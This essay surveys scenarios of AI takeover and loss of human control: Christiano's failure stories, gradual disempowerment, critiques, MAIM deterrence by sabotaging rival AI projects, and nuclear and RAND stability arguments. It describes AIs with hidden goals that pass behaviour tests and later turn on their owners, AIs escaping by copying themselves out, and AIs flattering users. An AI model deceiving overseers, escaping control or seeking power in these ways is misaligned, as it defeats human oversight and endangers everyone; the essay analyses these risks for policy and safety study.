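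The same could happen to institutions. An AI that a police force trains to reduce complaints might end up suppressing them, and one that a company trains to raise profits might learn to manipulate customers and regulators. People can correct the targets for a while. But as the systems get more complicated, people need AI to do the correcting, and they have to train that AI on targets with the same fault. A country that slows down falls behind. Because people are getting richer, they may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

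The other danger is more sudden. Developers train AI by keeping whatever performs well, and an AI that wanted influence for its own sake would perform well to gain it. Testing for good behaviour may just select the AIs that are best at seeming well behaved. Such systems could be useful for years. But once society has automated so much that it could not recover if many systems failed together, these AIs would have more to gain by turning on their owners. Christiano thought the collapse would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, with each failure setting off others.

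Neither scenario requires a project with a secret lead. The AIs, some of which have hidden goals, are ordinary products from many developers, and they have influence because customers chose to use them.

Readers of the essay pointed out that its ending may differ less from the old story than it seems. One wrote that any army worth having would consist of robots by the time of the collapse, so the AIs could still take the world by force. Another wrote that if AIs can merge more easily than human companies can, a country that lets them merge might gain an economic advantage, until a single AI runs its whole economy and eventually has a decisive advantage over everyone. Christiano accepted that this could make matters worse. He also granted that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the old picture, because there would be little time to deploy AI widely and the same problems would arise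 inside one laboratory.

### How people could become unnecessary

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people to do the work. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reasons to educate people and to avoid provoking them too far. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

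AI weakens these reasons one at a time. Companies replace workers because AI is cheaper, then let it make decisions because waiting for human review slows them down. People stop learning skills that AI may soon have, which makes them easier to replace. As wages shrink, governments come to rely on taxing AI profits. They then lose less by ignoring voters, and they have automated police that never refuse an order.

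A booming economy could hide much of this. Suppose output grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 6%. Workers as a group would earn the same as before, but they would have a much smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of share "relative disempowerment". It becomes absolute if AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

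Culture could drift in the same way. An ideology that harms its followers has always been limited, because enough of them must stay alive to spread it. If AI systems can spread it instead, that limit disappears.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when governments try to correct the economy, or voters try to correct the government, they often move the problem somewhere else. If a government pays everyone an income from AI profits, citizens depend on the government when it no longer depends on them. Companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying against rules that would restrain them.

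In this account, competition causes the loss of human control that a large lead causes in the takeover story. A company with no close rival could keep people in charge without falling behind, but one of twenty equal companies might not be able to. Even if everything happened in public, with good statistics, people might be unable to stop it, because any company or country that held back alone would lose ground. The blog post *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" is relative to the usual takeover story and may still mean only a few years.

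### Who would still be in charge?

The most detailed reply is an Alignment Forum post, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. The post accepts that wages may disappear but questions whether AIs would end up with the money. It argues that the income would go to people, because they own the companies and the computers, and that if AIs did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. The human owners would also decide what culture to pay for.

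The author finds it harder to explain why those at the top would lose power. A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI is truthful and does what they want, it will warn them that they are about to lose power, and a group that small should be able to agree on how to avoid it. The author therefore thinks the convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. To the author, a future in which AI is technically aligned and all humans lose power anyway seemed about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

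This is a good argument against the claim that everybody would lose control, but people outside the few dozen still could. If the few dozen coordinate well enough to keep control of everything, they are close to being a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even without a runaway project. The argument also depends on what "aligned" means, since an AI that does what its developer wants may flatter its users if flattery sells.

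In the post's strongest case for gradual disempowerment, about twenty leading developers and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers who would rather not hear bad news. People who insist on truthful AI are also more reluctant to let AI make decisions, so they own a smaller share of the economy every year. The author found this version more convincing than expected.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. They include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process, as if nobody would strike, protest or vote against what was happening. Jedlička cites Roland, a historian of warfare, who wrote that technology opens a door but that people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička also argues that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval, or "social singularity", before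 the AI arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would displace those who resist, but their argument applies to companies and countries acting alone. It is less convincing if a strong political movement appears in several leading countries at once. The gradual disempowerment story therefore has no runaway leader, secrecy or wish to take over, but it depends on a weak reaction by others at least as much as the Omega Team story does.

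### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a much stronger reaction. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is an AI entrepreneur. They accept most of the takeover story. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, and note that even if this made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They call fully automated AI research an "intelligence recursion" and think the first state to go through one might gain complete dominance.

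For that reason, they argue, other states would not let it happen. A rival that builds superintelligence can do what it likes to everyone else if it keeps control, and puts everyone in danger if it doesn't. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. But a government afraid of losing an AI race might accept a risk above 10%, and its neighbours would share that risk without having agreed to it.

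A state that feels threatened can first spy on the project, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training of its models, then openly attack the power and cooling of its data centres, and finally fire missiles at the data centres or threaten something else the rival values. Hendrycks and colleagues think nobody can currently defend a large data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could get at it during construction. If every state understands this, none has much reason to try for a monopoly. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

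The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, because a nuclear power deters an attack by promising to retaliate afterwards, whereas a state practising MAIM would strike before the project was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that this removes one difficulty, since sabotage can work even if the victim never learns who did it.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the same reasoning against an American Manhattan Project for AI, much as Katzke and Futerman had. They argue that satellites would see a compound in the desert, that many of the best researchers there would be Chinese citizens, and that China would not simply wait for the result.

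### Would anyone have stopped the Omegas?

Tegmark's story of the Omega Team is a useful test because it includes a timetable. Prometheus takes off within a day, so a foreign government that waited for signs of an intelligence recursion would have missed the entire takeoff.

The Omegas need years to turn their AI into power, and they can be stopped during most of that time. Prometheus sits in a locked room without an internet connection, which protects it from hackers but not from people talking about it. Hendrycks and colleagues think one unknown flaw in the workplace program Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. An intelligence agency already watching the company could probably have learned the secret within weeks. An agency that became curious only when the films appeared would still have had a long time to find out who was behind them, and later to notice the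 new data centres.

The Omegas' caution would also have made the attack easier. They keep the main system in one place for fear that it will escape, so a police raid or a single missile could end the project in its first months. In the version where Prometheus escapes, it soon runs on the computers of people worldwide who bought its games, so bombing a data centre would achieve very little. The same is true of Bostrom's AI in its covert phase and of Sable after it copies itself out of Galvanic. Sabotage therefore works much better against people who use an AI to take over than against an AI that has already escaped.

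The threat of sabotage would not deter the Omegas, however, because they expect to stay hidden.

### Unclear red lines

Deterrence usually needs a line that everyone can recognise. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that progress in AI has no marker as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. Hendrycks suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research.

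David Abecassis, who later co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, thought this would be far too late. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, he argued that AI takes over research gradually, so a project can always move a little further without giving its rival a clear reason to attack. A company could also keep one person approving each step and deny that its research was fully automated. METR's time horizons have since risen quickly but fairly smoothly, with no obvious place to draw a line, which supports his argument.

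Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line can be useful without being precise. American generals have said that a bad enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how bad, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point about attacks that a state would have to plan, but it is less reassuring about AI research, where a company could cross an unstated line during an ordinary week's work without its government noticing.

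### Progress that nobody can see

A rival also has to know how much progress the other side has made. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which needed much less computing power than its American competitors, surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

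Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. The United States might attack China for stockpiling chips that were meant for an ordinary cloud computing service, or might notice nothing until China had won. Each side would also struggle to tell whether the other's spies wanted to check on its progress or steal its methods.

Kaplan's training figures make Arnold's worry more serious because they suggest that a company could train a leading model unnoticed among its ordinary work.

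Arnold also doubted that spies could keep up with a sudden breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals enough time to act. MAIM therefore depends on a takeoff of roughly the length Bostrom called moderate, because nobody could respond within a week, and there may be no runaway project to sabotage if takeoff lasts decades.

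### Is delay enough?

Even a well-timed attack may only slow a project down, because developers save copies of their models during training and can go back to an earlier one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis reported that in war games about AI, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued more slowly.

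A little algebra shows why this matters. Let winning be worth 1 to a state, let sabotage cost it c, and let holding back cost it d. If sabotage succeeds with probability p, and a project that escapes it always wins, the state does better to hold back when

p > (1 + d) / (1 + c)

If a state loses c = 1 when its project is sabotaged and d = 0.1 when it stops voluntarily, sabotage has to succeed more than 55% of the time to give it a reason to stop. If c and d are equal, even certain sabotage does not. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised this objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they wrote that halting a programme hurts a state essentially as much as losing it to an attack.

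To deter such a state, its rival has to make c larger than d by threatening targets beyond the project, such as power plants or military bases. Abecassis noted that this turns a fairly limited threat into one that could easily start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that states will be tempted to attack each other's AI projects whether or not anyone names the temptation, and that it would be better if they first agreed on inspections and on what each step means. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than saying the standoff is already the default and fairly stable. The plan is also circular, as Abecassis observed. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry it out. He preferred to draw the line much earlier, at the making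 of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see.

### From better AI to more power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the leading project's AI would bring it much power quickly, even if nobody stopped it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. Factory owners could buy electric motors decades before they got much benefit from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI. A laboratory can produce a better model in months, but other people then have to build products with it, and organisations have to change their rules and habits before the products make much difference. This takes longer still where mistakes can kill people.

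The best reply is that the leader may not need anyone else to adopt its AI. A company can immediately use its AI for its own research. In *AI 2027*, governments let AI direct the construction of new factories in special zones, away from established practices. Armies that fear defeat may also adopt new technology faster than hospitals do.

The slow growth of world output so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between ability and adoption. But slow adoption doesn't always protect people from a takeover, because it also leaves the leader's opponents poorly equipped to resist.

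A second doubt concerns war. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that supporters of an AI race tend to treat as one: that an AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have one, that the country could get it soon enough to justify the cost, and that racing is the best choice even after rivals react. Mateusz mainly disputes the third. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the governments it wanted. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have driven off everyone who tried to make contact, despite having Stone Age technology.

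These cases show that a stronger country often can't get what it wants with the losses and effort it will accept. They are weaker evidence about what it could do if it tried as hard as possible. Nobody has much reason to conquer North Sentinel, and the United States fought limited wars with a small part of its resources. In Afghanistan it quickly drove the Taliban from power, then spent two decades failing to build a government that could survive without it, partly because there were too few reliable officials, police and soldiers. Advanced AI might do these jobs reliably, which is why *AI-Enabled Coups* treats replacing the people who do them as so dangerous.

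Mateusz's other warning holds up better. A race might leave the United States able to defeat all its rivals together in a war, but only with heavy losses. It would then have provoked everyone without gaining the power to dictate terms, and would face Branwen's question about what to do next.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear power?

Nuclear weapons make the military argument much stronger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, contains differing views on most of the dangers. One contributor, James Fearon, argues that AGI would give no country either a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike or a perfect defence against them. Both tasks are extremely complicated, and nobody can test them realistically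 beforehand. The defender can also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country with a huge lead in wealth and conventional weapons could not safely invade a rival with comparable nuclear forces.

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. On average, three would get through, and the chance of stopping all 300 is about 5%. To raise that chance to 95%, the attacker would need about a 99.98% chance of stopping each warhead.

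Like Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and colleagues think that better sensors and missile defences might make the weapons vulnerable. The calculation above also assumes that the warheads fail independently, whereas a cyberattack on the command system might disable them all at once. That is the attacker's best hope, but a leader would have to risk losing several cities on a cyberattack that nobody had ever tried in full. Fearon's argument makes it much harder to believe that a lead of a few months, or even a couple of years, would let one state dominate the others.

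The deterrence argument has less bearing on the other stories. A nuclear arsenal deters people who have cities to lose. It would not deter a misaligned AI that didn't care about losing cities, and it would not help against insiders who seized control of the country that owned it. The Omegas get around nuclear deterrence by persuading governments to shrink their arsenals. Fearon worries less about war between great powers than about AI that helps small groups build biological or chemical weapons, or turn a society against itself.

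### Fear of a decisive lead

Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that a government might attack a rival because it wrongly believed the rival would soon be able to disarm it. Fear of a decisive strategic advantage could therefore cause a war even if nobody could ever gain one.

The contributors disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it, while Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger because companies in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race staying open, but fierce competition gives companies and governments good reasons to hide what they have. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect ordinary arms control to fail because military and civilian AI are so alike. They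 suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that keep the two distinguishable.

More recent work at RAND looks for ways to make coming first in the AI race less important. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, much as the superpowers stabilized their nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly prefers restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. A RAND paper on resilience argues that companies or countries that lose the race to advanced AI could still overtake the winner later if they cope better with the accidents and disruption that AI causes.

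The military gains might also take time to arrive. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) concluded that American forces might have to change important parts of how they operate to get the full benefit of AI. One contest they examined was between hiding and finding, which will largely decide whether submarines and mobile missiles remain safe.

Resilience conflicts with one part of MAIM, the proposal that states agree not to fortify their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues propose this because a project that nobody can sabotage frightens everyone else. Frelinger and Mueller want an AI industry that can withstand disruption, so that nobody gains much by attacking it. Which advice is better depends on how large the first-mover advantage is. If the first superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world, rivals need to be able to stop the project, so data centres should stay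 vulnerable. If latecomers can recover, as RAND suggests, protecting data centres is safer, because a war to avoid coming second would be more dangerous than coming second.
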